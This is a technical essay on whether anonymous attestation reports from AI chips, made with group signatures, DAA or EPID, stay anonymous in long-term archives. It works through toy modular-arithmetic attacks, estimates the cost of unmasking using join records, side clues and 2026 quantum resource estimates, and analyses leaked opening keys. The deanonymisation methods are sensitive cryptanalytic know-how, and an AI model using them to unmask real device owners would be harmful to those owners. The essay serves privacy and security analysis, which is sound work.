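# Long-term anonymity of archived AI chip attestations against future cryptanalysis

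## Anonymous chip reports, opening authorities and archives

In remote attestation, a computing device signs a statement about its identity, configuration or activity, and a distant party checks it. NVIDIA, the largest maker of AI chips, describes it as a cryptographic check of claims about hardware and software that lets parties trust each other. Companies mostly use it before sending secrets to a rented machine. For example, a customer may check that a GPU is genuine and runs unmodified firmware before uploading a model to it. Researchers in AI governance would also like regulators or treaty partners to use it to check AI chips' identity and activity remotely.

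An attestation normally shows which chip made it, but it does not have to. David Chaum and Eugène van Heyst introduced group signatures in 1991. Any member of a group can sign, and the signature proves only that some member did, but a designated authority can identify the signer. An AI chip with a group signing key could send anonymous reports, which prove that they come from a genuine chip in a large group but hide which one. The verifier receives and checks the reports. The opening authority can use a secret opening key to trace a report to the chip that made it.

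A verifier may store reports for decades. In that time, the cryptography that hides which chip made each report may be broken, or the opening key may leak. Either event would allow retroactive unmasking, in which somebody identifies the chips behind reports, or links reports from the same chip, years after they were sent.

Anonymous reporting with an opening authority has been proposed for AI chips, but NVIDIA's GPUs do not offer it. Research on its long-term anonymity concerns signatures, credentials and trusted hardware in general, so any conclusion about AI chips is an extrapolation.

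### What chips reveal today

A third party might want to know a distant chip's model, firmware, location and workload limits. Current attestation handles the model and firmware well. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes attestation as a request for evidence that hardware "is what it claims to be", runs the right firmware and has the right configuration.

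Workload limits are harder. In *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, Gloria Z (2026) asks whether a chip could be made to run only particular models, or at least be unable to run forbidden software undetected. (A TEE, or trusted execution environment, is an isolated area of a processor that can attest to the software inside it.) She suggests forcing every use of a model through approved software with access controls, safety filters and audit logs. The attestation then covers the limit indirectly, because it shows which software the machine loaded and an auditor has to work out what that software permits. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) points out that NVIDIA's mechanism does not establish the machine's physical location.

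Do today's accelerators identify themselves when they attest? NVIDIA's do. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security analysis of NVIDIA's confidential computing, sets out the procedure:

1. Each GPU carries a unique Device Identity Key, fused into the hardware, and a matching certificate that leads back to NVIDIA's root certificate.
2. At boot the GPU mixes its fused secret with hashes of its firmware to derive a second key pair, the attestation key. The identity key signs a certificate for it.
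3. The verifier retrieves a chain of five certificates, the device's own among them, and asks NVIDIA's online status service whether anyone has revoked them.
4. The GPU signs a report with the attestation key. The report holds 64 measurement records, each with a hash of some component, and a block of data that identifies the driver and firmware. The verifier compares the hashes with reference values from NVIDIA.

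The verifier has the chip's individual certificate before it sees any report, and the status queries could let NVIDIA see which chip somebody is checking. The processed result also identifies the chip. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists the result's fields, which include the hardware model, driver and firmware versions, secure-boot and debug status, and a "Universal Entity Id", but not location or workload. NVIDIA's *Blackwell Single GPU Attestation Example* states that the newer Blackwell GPUs produce the same claims as the Hopper generation. Accelerators from AMD or Google may behave differently.

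An anonymous report would hide which chip made a statement, and therefore who owns the chip. This is different from the privacy Gloria Z wants to protect, which is that of users' prompts and data, because she worries about surveillance of users. A regulator checking that every chip in a licensed fleet runs approved firmware doesn't need to know which company's chips reported on which day. But if a report shows a violation, the regulator will want to know whose chip sent it.

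### Group signatures

The standard definitions come from Bellare, Micciancio and Warinschi (2003), in *Foundations of Group Signatures*. They start from a group with fixed membership and four algorithms, then extend the model so that members can join later. That makes five operations:

- **Set up** creates a group public key, an issuing key and an opening key.
- **Join** uses the issuing key to give member $i$ a secret signing key. The party that does this is the issuer, for chips probably the manufacturer.
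- **Sign** turns a message $m$ and a member's signing key into a signature $\sigma$.
- **Verify** takes the group public key, $m$ and $\sigma$, and accepts or rejects.
- **Open** takes the opening key, $m$ and $\sigma$, and returns the member's number $i$ or a failure symbol.

In the extended model, different managers hold the issuing key and the opening key. A chip maker could therefore admit chips to the group while a court or an international inspectorate held the power to trace them.

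The definition of anonymity takes the form of a guessing game. The attacker receives the secret signing keys of all members and picks two of them, $i_0$ and $i_1$, together with a message. One of the two signs the message, and the attacker has to tell which. It may ask for the opening of any signature except the one in question. If $\mathrm{Exp}_b$ stands for the attacker's output when member $i_b$ signed, the attacker's advantage is

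$$\mathrm{Adv} = \Pr[\mathrm{Exp}_1 = 1] - \Pr[\mathrm{Exp}_0 = 1].$$

A scheme is fully anonymous if this advantage is negligible for every polynomial-time attacker, meaning that the advantage shrinks faster than any inverse polynomial as the keys get longer. When members can join later, the attacker also receives the issuing key. For chips, this means that a manufacturer that kept every signing key it ever issued still could not tell which chip made a report, as long as it lacked the opening key and the scheme's mathematical assumptions held.

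In the game for traceability, the other main promise, the attacker gets the opening key and can take over any number of members. It wins if it produces a valid signature that the opening algorithm either fails to trace or traces to a member who was not taken over and never signed that message. The attacker does not get the issuing key, because anyone with that key could enrol dummy members and sign through them.

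If someone steals the opening key, the chips' reports are no longer anonymous, but the system still appears to work normally. Traceability is unaffected, so reports still verify and nobody can forge them.

In Bellare and colleagues' construction, a member signs the message with a personal key, then encrypts that signature, the certificate and the member's number under the opening authority's public key. The member attaches a zero-knowledge proof (a proof that reveals nothing beyond the truth of the statement) that the ciphertext contains what it should. The final signature consists of the ciphertext and the proof. Bellare and colleagues present the construction to show that such schemes can exist, and describe it as too slow for practical use. But the same outline is common in practical schemes, and in any scheme that follows it, every anonymous report contains, in encrypted form, the identity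 of the chip that signed it.

An anonymous signature scheme can also work without an opening authority. In *Direct Anonymous Attestation*, Brickell, Camenisch and Chen (2004) describe such a scheme (DAA), which they characterise as a group signature that nobody can open. The Trusted Computing Group, an industry standards body, adopted it for the trusted platform module, a security chip for computers. The user and the recipient decide for each signature whether it should be linkable to others. Linkable signatures carry a pseudonym, a value derived from the chip's secret and a context, which is the same for all of that chip's linkable reports in that context. A verifier can then tell that two reports came from one chip without learning which chip. If somebody extracts a chip's keys and publishes them, verifiers can also recognise signatures made with those keys.

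DAA has no opening key for an attacker to steal, but this also means that a suspicious report stays anonymous to a regulator unless the key behind it becomes public. The mathematical risk remains, because DAA's security proof relies on the strong RSA and decisional Diffie–Hellman assumptions, both of which a large quantum computer would break.

Group-based attestation has been used commercially, but its record in data centres is discouraging. Under Enhanced Privacy ID (EPID), Intel gave each processor a unique signing key belonging to a group, for "privacy focused" use on PCs and workstations. Verifiers used EPID to check enclaves, the protected regions that Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX) create. Intel dropped EPID from newer server processors, mainly because data-centre customers had moved to ordinary elliptic-curve signatures (ECDSA), which Intel says gave them more control and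 less reliance on its infrastructure. Intel discontinued the EPID attestation service on April 2, 2025, and now supports only ECDSA for SGX remote attestation. Customers seem to have given up anonymity without much regret, but their stated complaint was about dependence on Intel, so this doesn't show that they disliked anonymity.

### The archive

All the arithmetic uses the same example, a fleet of one million chips that each send one report a day for five years. Five years with one leap day have 1,826 days, so each chip sends 1,826 reports and the fleet sends 1.826 billion.

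A verifier that stores the reports it receives has copies of them, and other parties may have had the chance to make their own. For example, when a customer uses Intel's attestation service for a machine with a GPU, Intel checks the processor's evidence and passes the GPU's evidence to NVIDIA's service. Handling a report doesn't necessarily mean storing it, but anyone who handles one can copy it, and so can a backup contractor or an intruder. For questions of anonymity, the archive consists of all these copies. The chip's owner controls few of them and cannot know how many exist.

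A current draft standard gives an idea of what lies in a stored report. Kostal, Yeluri and colleagues (2026), in *EAT Attestation Result (EAR) profile for Intel® Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)*, define a common format for results that cover an Intel processor and NVIDIA GPUs in Microsoft's cloud. Their sample contains:

- the times at which the result was issued and expires, and a nonce (a one-time value that shows freshness);
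- an identifier for the virtual machine and another for the physical Intel platform;
- an entity identifier for the GPU and the public half of its attestation key;
- the GPU's model, and the expiry dates of its certificates to the second;
- optionally, the complete raw evidence.

An anonymous version would have to drop every identifier on that list, including the raw evidence and the attestation key, and replace the individual certificate chain with a group signature. It could keep the time, nonce, model, firmware versions and verdict.

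An anonymously signed report can still help identify its chip through its contents. In the anonymity game, both candidates sign the *same* message, so the definition doesn't cover clues in the message itself. If 300 of the million chips run an unusual firmware version, a report that mentions this version must have come from one of those 300, however good the signature is. Batching can also link reports. Intel's service accepts up to eight GPUs in a single request, and a stored batch of eight would show that those reports belong together without any attack on the cryptography.

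The join record is a separate file with a different owner, the issuer. For each chip admitted to the group, it links the member number or credential to the serial number and perhaps the buyer. For the example fleet it has a million lines, which is tiny compared with the reports. Opening a signature yields only a member number $i$, so somebody has to use the join record to look up which physical chip that is.

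Someone who had both files and could break the signatures' anonymity could work out how many chips each owner ran, when new ones entered service, how quickly each owner updated its firmware, and on which days particular machines stopped reporting.

### How old anonymity ends

The anonymity guarantee covers only attackers that run in polynomial time and do not have the opening key.

Anonymity is called computational when it lasts only while some mathematical problem stays infeasible to solve. If somebody builds a quantum computer large enough to solve that problem, or finds a fast algorithm for it, the signature no longer hides which chip made it. How an attack on a stored signature proceeds depends on the scheme. Once a method is known, anyone with a copy of the archive and enough computing power can use it, and the opening authority cannot prevent this.

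The opening key can also leak through theft, bribery or a careless backup. This could happen in the first week of operation, without any advance in mathematics. A government could have the same effect by taking over the authority and opening reports in bulk. In the simplest arrangement, one opening key serves the whole fleet for all five years, so a single leak exposes 1.83 billion reports. A design needs separate defenses against a stolen key and a solved mathematical problem, because careful key management addresses only the first and a signature scheme that resists quantum computers addresses only the second.

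How much the attacker learns also varies. It may link several reports, finding out that they came from the same chip, or name the chip, finding out which one it was. Bellare and colleagues conclude that anonymity and unlinkability are technically the same property. Anonymity implies unlinkability because the attacker in their game holds every member's signing key. If it could link signatures, it could sign something with the key of $i_0$ and find out whether $i_0$ made the signature in question by checking whether the two link.

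Someone who has stolen an archive usually holds no chip's signing key, and for them, linking reports from the same chip is a separate step from naming the chip. Linking alone would sort the example archive into a million unnamed groups of 1,826 reports. If the attacker knows from a network log or an invoice where one report came from, they can give the other 1,825 in its group the same name. Missing reports could also identify groups. If a data centre lost power on three known dates, its chips' groups would have no reports for those dates.

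Anonymity differs from a signature's other guarantees in when a break does its damage. Suppose that chips start using a scheme in 2027 and that in 2040 somebody learns to forge its signatures. Forgery can harm only verifiers who accept a forged signature after the attack exists, and they can stop accepting the scheme once they hear of it. A report that a verifier received in 2030 is still good evidence, since nobody could have forged it then.

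The exception is backdating, since a forger in 2040 can write "2030" on a report. A verifier can catch this if it has a dated record of what it received in 2030, but that gives it a reason to keep the reports that endanger anonymity. Bellare and colleagues discuss forward-secure schemes as another defence, for cases where the attacker has stolen a signing key. Members' signing keys change every period, so a key stolen today cannot sign for earlier periods. This does not improve anonymity, which their definition already requires to hold even if every signing key is stolen.

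The attacker in the anonymity game receives a signature and tries to compute who signed it, without needing the victim's cooperation or a verifier to accept anything afterwards. An attack developed in 2040 would therefore work on a report from 2027 as well as on one from the day before. Switching to a better scheme does not protect reports that already exist. If the example fleet changes its signature scheme after 1,000 days, the remaining 826 million reports get the new protection, while the one billion already signed keep the old. The verifier can delete those one billion reports, and perhaps should do so before the switch, but it can delete only the copies it controls.

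## What a stored pairing-based report gives away when discrete logarithms become easy

Most practical group signatures hide the signer with cryptography that depends on discrete logarithms. If $h = g^x$, then $x$ is the discrete logarithm of $h$ to the base $g$. Anyone can compute $h$ from $x$ quickly, but in a well-chosen group no ordinary computer can recover $x$ from $h$. A large quantum computer could, using an algorithm that Peter Shor published in 1994. The number of logarithms an attacker needs depends on the scheme. For the example archive of 1.826 billion reports, it ranges from two to more than a million.

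These pairing-based schemes use elliptic curves with a bilinear map $e$, which satisfies $e(u^a, v^b) = e(u, v)^{ab}$. The map lets a verifier check relations between secret exponents without seeing them. Once discrete logarithms are easy to compute, anyone with the stored report can recover those exponents.

### Inside a group signature

In *Short Group Signatures*, Boneh, Boyen and Shacham (2004) designed a scheme with 192-byte signatures. They intended it for attestation by desktop PCs and for cars that broadcast their speed and position to nearby cars, where a signature had to stay under 250 bytes.

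The issuer holds a secret number $\gamma$. It gives each chip a pair $(A, z)$, where $z$ is random and $A = g_1^{1/(\gamma+z)}$ for a public value $g_1$. $A$ serves as the chip's membership credential, and in practice no two chips have the same one. The opening key consists of two secret exponents, $x_1$ and $x_2$. The matching public values $u$, $v$ and $h$ satisfy

$$u^{x_1} = v^{x_2} = h.$$

For every signature the chip picks new random numbers $a$ and $b$ and encrypts its credential:

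$$T_1 = u^a, \qquad T_2 = v^b, \qquad T_3 = A\,h^{a+b}.$$

$T_3$ is the credential multiplied by a mask, $h^{a+b}$. Someone who knows $x_1$ and $x_2$ can rebuild the mask from the other two values, because $T_1^{x_1} = u^{a x_1} = h^a$ and likewise $T_2^{x_2} = h^b$. So the opening authority computes

$$A = \frac{T_3}{T_1^{x_1}\,T_2^{x_2}}.$$

A toy version of this encryption uses whole numbers modulo 23, keeping only the remainder after division by 23. Let $u = 2$, $v = 9$ and $h = 8$, with the opening key $x_1 = 3$ and $x_2 = 5$. These values are consistent because $2^3 = 8$ and $9^5 = 8$ modulo 23. A chip with the credential $A = 13$ picks $a = 4$ and $b = 6$, then computes $T_1 = 2^4 = 16$, $T_2 = 9^6 = 3$ and $T_3 = 13 \cdot 8^{10} = 16$. To open the report, the authority computes the mask, $16^3 \cdot 3^5 = 2 \cdot 13 = 3$, and divides $T_3$ by it. Dividing by 3 means multiplying by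 8, because $3 \cdot 8 = 24 = 1$, so the authority gets $16 \cdot 8 = 128 = 13$, the chip's credential.

A real signature has nine fields. The last six belong to a zero-knowledge proof that the chip holds a valid pair $(A, z)$ and encrypted that same $A$.

| Field | How the chip computes it | What an attacker with discrete logarithms learns |
|---|---|---|
| $T_1$ | $u^a$ | the random number $a$ |
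| $T_2$ | $v^b$ | the random number $b$ |
| $T_3$ | $A\,h^{a+b}$ | the credential $A$, after removing the mask |
| $c$ | a hash of the message, $T_1$ to $T_3$ and the proof's intermediate values | nothing more about the chip |
| $s_a$, $s_b$ | new random numbers plus $c \cdot a$ and $c \cdot b$ | nothing more |
| $s_z$ | a new random number plus $c \cdot z$ | nothing more |
| $s_1$, $s_2$ | new random numbers plus $c \cdot za$ and $c \cdot zb$ | nothing more |

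The last six fields reveal nothing more about the chip, even to an attacker with unlimited computing power, because an outsider could have made them up. Boneh and colleagues prove that someone who has only $T_1$, $T_2$ and $T_3$, and doesn't know the chip's credential or any of its random numbers, can produce these fields with exactly the same probabilities as a real chip. The whole leak is in those three encrypted values, which account for 513 of the signature's 1,533 bits.

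The name "BBS" can cause confusion because it now usually refers to a related credential scheme, BBS+. *BBS+ Applications, Standardization, and a Bit of Theory* (Bernstein and Kalos, 2023) explicitly distinguishes the two. The holder of a BBS+ credential randomises it again for each proof, and a basic BBS+ proof contains no encrypted credential for an authority to open, so the attack on $T_1$ to $T_3$ doesn't apply to it.

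### Two logarithms for the whole archive

An attacker can compute the opening key from the public key alone, without any reports. The public key contains $u$, $v$ and $h$, and the opening key consists of the logarithms of $h$ to the bases $u$ and $v$. In the toy group, the attacker can find them by listing powers until reaching $h = 8$. The powers of 2 are 2, 4, 8, so $x_1 = 3$. The powers of 9 are 9, 12, 16, 6, 8, so $x_2 = 5$. A real group has far too many elements to list (about $2^{170}$ with the parameters that Boneh and colleagues suggested), so the attacker needs a quantum computer or a mathematical advance.

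Suppose the toy archive holds three reports, whose values $(T_1, T_2, T_3)$ are $(16, 3, 16)$, $(6, 16, 12)$ and $(4, 8, 3)$. They have no visible connection. With $x_1 = 3$ and $x_2 = 5$, the first two open to 13 and the third opens to 6, so the first two came from one chip and the third from another.

The attacker could also find $a$ and $b$ for each report separately by taking the logarithms of $T_1$ and $T_2$. For the example archive, this would take 3.65 billion logarithms instead of two. It would make sense only if the public key had been lost, which is unlikely because every verifier needs a copy.

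Once the two logarithms are known, an ordinary computer can open every report in the archive. Each report takes two exponentiations and a division. At 10,000 exponentiations a second, a rough figure for a single processor core, the full archive would take about four days. Its 1.826 billion signatures, at 192 bytes each, take up about 351 gigabytes. A designer today would choose larger parameters than those of 2004, but the signatures would still fit on an ordinary disk.

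An attacker who can compute discrete logarithms can recover the authority's opening key from the public key, which everyone has, no matter how well the authority guarded the opening key.

One more logarithm, from the public key, gives the attacker the issuer's secret $\gamma$, which lets them enrol chips that don't exist. If they also take the logarithm of a credential $A$ they have already opened, they get that chip's $z$, which completes its signing key. They can then forge reports that open to a real chip. If somebody publishes a list of unmasked reports in 2040, an accused owner can therefore argue that it may include backdated forgeries, but this does little for an owner who wanted the true reports to stay anonymous.

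### Schemes without an opening key

DAA and EPID have no opening authority, so their public keys contain no pair of exponents that opens everything. Their weak point is in the reports. Each chip has a secret number $f$, and a report contains a base $B$ together with

$$K = B^f.$$

If the verifier wants to link a chip's reports within some context, the chip derives $B$ from the name of that context, and $K$ is the chip's pseudonym there. Otherwise, the chip uses a new $B$ for each report.

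The pair lets verifiers recognise stolen keys. Once a chip's $f$ is public, a verifier can compute $B^f$ for any report and compare the result with $K$. Brickell and Li (2010), in *Enhanced Privacy ID from Bilinear Pairing for Hardware Authentication and Attestation*, acknowledge that putting a chip's key on the revocation list also makes all of its earlier signatures traceable, which they intended as a penalty for the revoked device. Their anonymity game therefore forbids the attacker from obtaining the keys of the two candidate chips, whereas in the game of Bellare and colleagues the attacker has every member's key.

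Brickell and Li decided against adding an opening authority because it could trace any signature at any time without the user's knowledge. With EPID, a user who doesn't find their chip on the revocation list can be sure that nobody is tracing it. If discrete logarithms became easy, users would lose this assurance, because an attacker could compute $f$ from a single report, as the logarithm of $K$ to the base $B$, and trace the chip without putting $f$ on any list.

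Suppose three reports in the toy group have the pairs $(B, K) = (4, 8)$, $(13, 9)$ and $(18, 3)$. The attacker lists the powers of 4 modulo 23, which are 4, 16, 18, 3, 12, 2, 8, and finds that $f = 7$ for the first report. After this one logarithm, they can test each of the other reports with a single exponentiation. The second report came from the same chip, because $13^7 = 9$ matches its $K$. The third came from a different chip, because $18^7 = 6$ and its $K$ is 3.

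### When no pseudonym is requested

In the deployed schemes, even a report without a pseudonym contains this pair. *A Symbolic Analysis of ECC-based Direct Anonymous Attestation* (Whitefield, Chen and colleagues, 2019) describes the version that early TPM 2.0 chips implemented, known as Mechanism 4 in the international standard ISO/IEC 20008-2. If the verifier names no context, the host computer picks a random base $J$, and the signature still contains $K = J^f$.

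The same signature contains a second pair. The chip's credential has four parts, two of which satisfy $D = B^f$. Before each signature, the host disguises the credential by raising all four parts to the same random power $l$, which turns $B$ into $S = B^l$ and $D$ into $W = D^l$. This hides the original values, but the same relation, $W = S^f$, still holds. An attacker can get $f$ from either pair, so leaving out the pseudonym would not protect a report made with this version.

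*One TPM to Bind Them All* (Camenisch, Chen and colleagues, 2017) points out that in existing schemes "even anonymous signatures" contain a pair of this kind. EPID also needs the pair for revocation, so that a revocation manager can block a chip using only one of its signatures, without knowing its key. The manager publishes the pair from the offending signature, and every other chip has to prove that its own $f$ didn't produce it. This requires each signature to contain a random $B$ and $B^f$.

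Camenisch and colleagues also present two schemes of their own, and these differ in a way that matters for old reports:

- In the version based on the strong Diffie–Hellman assumption, the chip always includes a pseudonym, and signs under a new context name when it wants to be unlinkable. That is the only such pair. The host randomises the credential so thoroughly that its other fields don't contain one. The scheme closely follows an earlier one by Camenisch, Drijvers and Lehmann (2016), in *Anonymous Attestation Using the Strong Diffie Hellman Assumption Revisited*.
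- The version based on the LRSW assumption, another relative of the discrete-logarithm problem, has the pseudonym and also a second pair in the randomised credential, much like Mechanism 4.

A designer could in principle remove the pseudonym from the strong Diffie–Hellman version, which would leave a report with no pair. Verifiers could then no longer recognise a stolen key or block a chip on the basis of one of its signatures. This seems a serious loss for AI chips, since the owner physically holds the chip and may have a reason to extract its key.

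The original DAA scheme of Brickell and colleagues, which uses RSA instead of elliptic curves, is also vulnerable to quantum attack. In *A Framework for Efficient Lattice-Based DAA*, Chen, El Kassem and colleagues (2019) state that a quantum attacker could break all the standardised DAA schemes. Intel has closed its EPID service, but this does not protect EPID signatures that verifiers had already stored.

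### How the work grows

To sort a whole DAA or EPID archive by chip, the attacker picks any report, computes its $f$, and tests that $f$ against all the others. The matches come from the same chip. The attacker then repeats this with any report not yet assigned to a chip. This takes one logarithm per chip, or a million for the example fleet, compared with two for the group signature.

Testing each new $f$ against every report not yet grouped also takes about 913 trillion exponentiations for a million chips. An attacker who can compute discrete logarithms very quickly could skip the tests and compute $f$ separately for each of the 1.826 billion reports.

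Linking reports takes far less computation if chips share bases. Suppose every chip uses the date as its context name, so that all reports from one day have the same $B$. Nobody can link reports now, because each chip sends only one a day. But an attacker who knows a chip's $f$ can compute $B^f$ once for each day and look the result up in a sorted list of that day's pseudonyms. For the whole fleet, this takes 1.826 billion exponentiations instead of 913 trillion. The table assumes the same 10,000 exponentiations a second on one core and excludes the time for the logarithms.

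| Target | Logarithms | Exponentiations | Time on one core |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group signature, whole archive | 2 | 3.65 billion | 4 days |
| DAA or EPID with random bases, one chip | 1 | 1.83 billion | 2 days |
| DAA or EPID with random bases, all chips | 1 million | 913 trillion | 2,900 years |
| DAA with one shared base per day, all chips | 1 million | 1.83 billion | 2 days |

A government or a large company could spread 2,900 core-years over many machines, so random bases only add computation. The million logarithms may be the greater obstacle, at least while each one occupies an expensive quantum computer. During that period, an archive of DAA reports would be much safer from bulk unmasking than an archive of group signatures. A single chip of special interest would not be much safer, because one logarithm and two days of computing are enough.

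If an AI chip had an opening authority and also included a DAA-style pair in its reports, the work listed in the second and third rows would not protect it, because the attacker would use the two logarithms of the opening key instead.

### What the join record adds

Opening a group signature in the scheme of Boneh and colleagues yields only the credential $A$. To identify the member, the authority needs the list of everyone's $A$, which is part of the join record. An attacker without the list can see that 1,826 reports have the same $A$, but not which chip they came from. The list would let the attacker match every report in the archive to its chip by looking up a million values.

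The attacker could not reconstruct the list in the scheme as Boneh and colleagues define it, because the issuer picks each $z$ at random. But a manufacturer might, for convenience, compute $z$ from the serial number with a fixed public formula. An attacker who had computed $\gamma$ could then work out the credential for every possible serial number, and so would have a join record without stealing one.

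In DAA, the join record contains a different value but has the same effect. As Whitefield and colleagues describe, a joining chip sends the issuer $P^f$, where $P$ is a fixed public element. The issuer uses the chip's endorsement key, which the manufacturer built in, to check that a genuine chip sent the value, so the issuer knows which chip is joining. Normally this doesn't help the issuer recognise the chip's later signatures. Camenisch and colleagues require a DAA scheme to keep signatures private even from a dishonest issuer.

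That protection fails when discrete logarithms are easy. In the toy example, the attacker finds $f = 7$, computes $P^7$ and looks for it in the join record. If $P = 3$, the entry is $3^7 = 2$. This takes one exponentiation per chip, or less than two minutes for a million chips. Camenisch and colleagues split $f$ into two parts, one kept by the security chip and one added by the host computer, so that a security chip with a hidden flaw can't compromise its owner's anonymity. The split doesn't prevent the look-up, because the issuer still receives a value computed from the whole of $f$.

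The attacker can also start from the join record. If they care about only one company, which owns 500 of the chips, they can take the logarithms of those 500 entries and test each $f$ against the stored reports. This takes about 913 billion exponentiations, or three core-years, and they don't have to sort anyone else's reports. Without the join record, they could not tell which reports to begin with.

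Tracing requires the join record, so a system with an opening authority must keep that record for as long as its operators want to identify violators. The issuer has it by default. If the issuer is also a verifier, or cooperates with one, it already has access to the two things the attack needs, the join record and the stored reports.

### One chip on one day

Suppose an attacker has the archive and can compute discrete logarithms, but has no join record. They know from an invoice or an informant that a particular chip was in a particular data centre on 14 March 2029. Can they find that chip's reports?

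An attacker who can compute discrete logarithms can sort the archive into a million groups, one per chip, but can't tell which group belongs to a particular chip just from knowing where it was on a given day. Every chip sent a report that day, and the reports have no location field, so all million groups fit. A fact about a chip is useful only if it corresponds to something in the report, such as a time, a firmware version or a missing day.

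A little more information narrows the search quickly. Suppose the attacker also has a network log showing that a report left the chip's machine at 03:17:42. If a million daily reports arrive evenly through the day, about 12 arrive in any one second, so about 12 groups remain. Suppose the attacker also knows that the chip ran a firmware version found on only 300 of the million chips. The chance that at least one of the other 11 chips ran it too is about one in 300, so the attacker has almost certainly found the right group.

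A network log from a different day helps if chips report at random times, because another sighting timed to the nearest second would almost always leave only one group. If each chip reports at the same second every day, the same 12 chips appear together in every log, so the new log adds nothing.

The verifier's logs may hold a better clue than any of these. In Mechanism 4, the signature includes a nonce that the verifier sent to the machine. If the logs record which network address received each nonce, the verifier can match an address to exactly one report, regardless of what the other million chips were doing.

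The choice of scheme affects how much computation the attack takes, but not its outcome. With group signatures, the attacker can open everything after computing two logarithms and then only has to compare the 12 groups. With DAA and random bases, the attacker would have to compute a logarithm for each of the 12 candidate reports and run 12 sets of tests, which would take about 25 days on one core.

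If the attack succeeds, the attacker can attach a name to the chip's other 1,825 reports. These show its firmware history over five years and the days on which it sent no report. The attacker still knows the chip's location only on 14 March 2029, because that information came from an outside source. If the owner sold the chip in 2030, the attacker might attribute the buyer's reports to the seller and could not detect the mistake. With the join record, the attacker could be sure of the chip's serial number, but not of whether the chip was later sold.

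The attacker may be able to extend the result to other chips. A stored batch of eight would add the chip's seven neighbours, for a total of 14,608 named reports. Chips that went silent on the same days and updated their firmware in the same hour probably belong to the same cluster. Such inferences from patterns get less reliable the further they go from the first chip.

An attacker's best clue is the chip itself, and with some hardware, having it makes computing discrete logarithms unnecessary. Camenisch and colleagues recount that Acar and colleagues had found a weakness in the TPM 2.0 interface of the time, which let the host computer make the chip raise any value to the power $f$. An attacker who took over the host could submit the base $B$ from every stored report, compare the result with $K$, and so identify all of the chip's old signatures without learning $f$. The same weakness made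 $f$ easier to compute by ordinary means, reducing the security level on a common type of 256-bit curve from 128 bits to 85.

Camenisch and colleagues propose that the chip derive its bases itself, by hashing a name, and refuse any others. The Trusted Computing Group had adopted some of their changes by the time they published. Even with this fix, a chip must produce the same pseudonym whenever it signs in the same context, so whoever controls the chip and its host can regenerate old pseudonyms and look for them in an archive. This attack needs neither a join record nor a quantum computer, and AI chips are exposed to it because owners resell them and a government might seize them.

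## When the attacks could become practical

No computer known to exist can find the discrete logarithms that would open the example archive. In 2026, however, several research groups published designs for quantum computers that could, and these would be far smaller than earlier designs required. The danger to an archive depends on when someone builds one and how long it takes to find each logarithm. An attacker needs two logarithms in total to open all the stored group signatures, but one per chip to sort an archive of DAA or EPID signatures.

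### How a quantum computer finds a logarithm

Suppose an attacker knows $g$ and $h = g^x$ and wants $x$. Shor's algorithm uses the function $f(a, b) = g^a h^b$, which equals $g^{a + xb}$. If $b$ goes up by 1 and $a$ goes down by $x$, the value stays the same, so the pattern of repetitions reveals $x$. In the toy group modulo 23, with $g = 2$ and $h = 8$, both $f(5, 1)$ and $f(2, 2)$ equal 3, because $x = 3$. An ordinary computer has to evaluate $f$ one pair at a time, and in a large group it would practically never find a repetition. A quantum computer can put all pairs into a superposition and compute $f$ for all of them in one pass. It can't read out the individual values, but after it applies the quantum Fourier transform, a measurement gives a random pair $(c, d)$ with $d = xc$ modulo the size of the group. The powers of 2 modulo 23 repeat after 11 steps, so the toy group has size 11,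 and the measurement might give $(4, 1)$. The attacker then solves $4x = 1$ modulo 11 and gets $x = 3$, because $4 \cdot 3 = 12 = 1$ modulo 11.

Researchers estimate how many qubits the necessary machine would need and how many gates it would have to run. A physical qubit is a piece of hardware, such as a superconducting circuit or a single atom, that holds one quantum bit and makes frequent errors. A logical qubit is an error-corrected qubit made of many physical ones, typically hundreds, according to *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* (Babbush and Neven, 2026). A Toffoli gate flips one qubit if two others are both 1. Toffoli gates are slow on an error-corrected machine, so their number largely determines the running time.

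### The designs of 2026

The estimates below are for 256-bit elliptic curves, mostly secp256k1, the curve behind Bitcoin's signatures.

The fastest design comes from Google's quantum laboratory and its partners. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues, 2026) describes one circuit with at most 1,200 logical qubits and 90 million Toffoli gates, and another with 1,450 and 70 million. Either would fit on fewer than 500,000 physical superconducting qubits. The estimates assume that one physical operation in a thousand goes wrong, that each qubit connects only to its four neighbours on a flat chip, and that the control system reacts within 10 microseconds. The computation then takes 23 minutes with the first circuit or 18 with the second. If the attacker knows the base of the logarithm in advance, the machine can do half the work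 beforehand and finish 12 or 9 minutes after it receives the value whose logarithm it must find.

Babbush and colleagues kept their circuits secret to avoid helping attackers. Instead, they published a zero-knowledge proof that they have circuits of the stated size which correctly add points on the curve for nine thousand random inputs. Point addition is the group operation on an elliptic curve and accounts for most of the computation. The proof is good evidence for the stated numbers of logical qubits and gates, but not for the assumptions about hardware.

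A design based on neutral atoms needs far fewer physical qubits but much more time. In *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits* (Cain, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a team from the company Oratomic and two Californian universities uses error-correcting codes that pack many logical qubits into one block of atoms. About 26,000 atoms would find a logarithm in 10 days, and 11,961 atoms would take about 264 days. The smallest version, with 9,739 atoms, would take about 900 days according to the paper's timing formula. All versions assume a round of error checks every millisecond. The 10-day version also assumes 130 Toffoli gates running in parallel, and Cain and colleagues call the figures for that version preliminary. According to Crypto Valley Journal's *Google Quantum AI sharply lowers the barrier to attacking Bitcoin's cryptography*, all nine authors hold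 shares in Oratomic.

IonQ, which builds trapped-ion computers, published its own estimate in September. In *Computing 256-bit elliptic curve discrete logarithms in 26 days*, Häner, Tripier and colleagues (2026) estimate that an attack would need 19,397 physical qubits and 25.7 days per attempt, with a 63% chance of success each time. That chance rests partly on a heuristic, and *We Just Published the First Full-Stack Blueprint for Breaking 256-Bit Elliptic-Curve Signatures* (IonQ, 2026) gives the provable minimum as 40.7%. IonQ is assessing its own architecture, but the estimate is detailed and includes the time needed to move ions. Häner and colleagues started from another researcher's circuits and reduced the requirement to about 40 million Toffoli gates with 1,450 logical qubits. Google's circuit with the same number of logical qubits needs 70 million gates, so Google's decision to keep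 it secret doesn't seem to have held others back for long.

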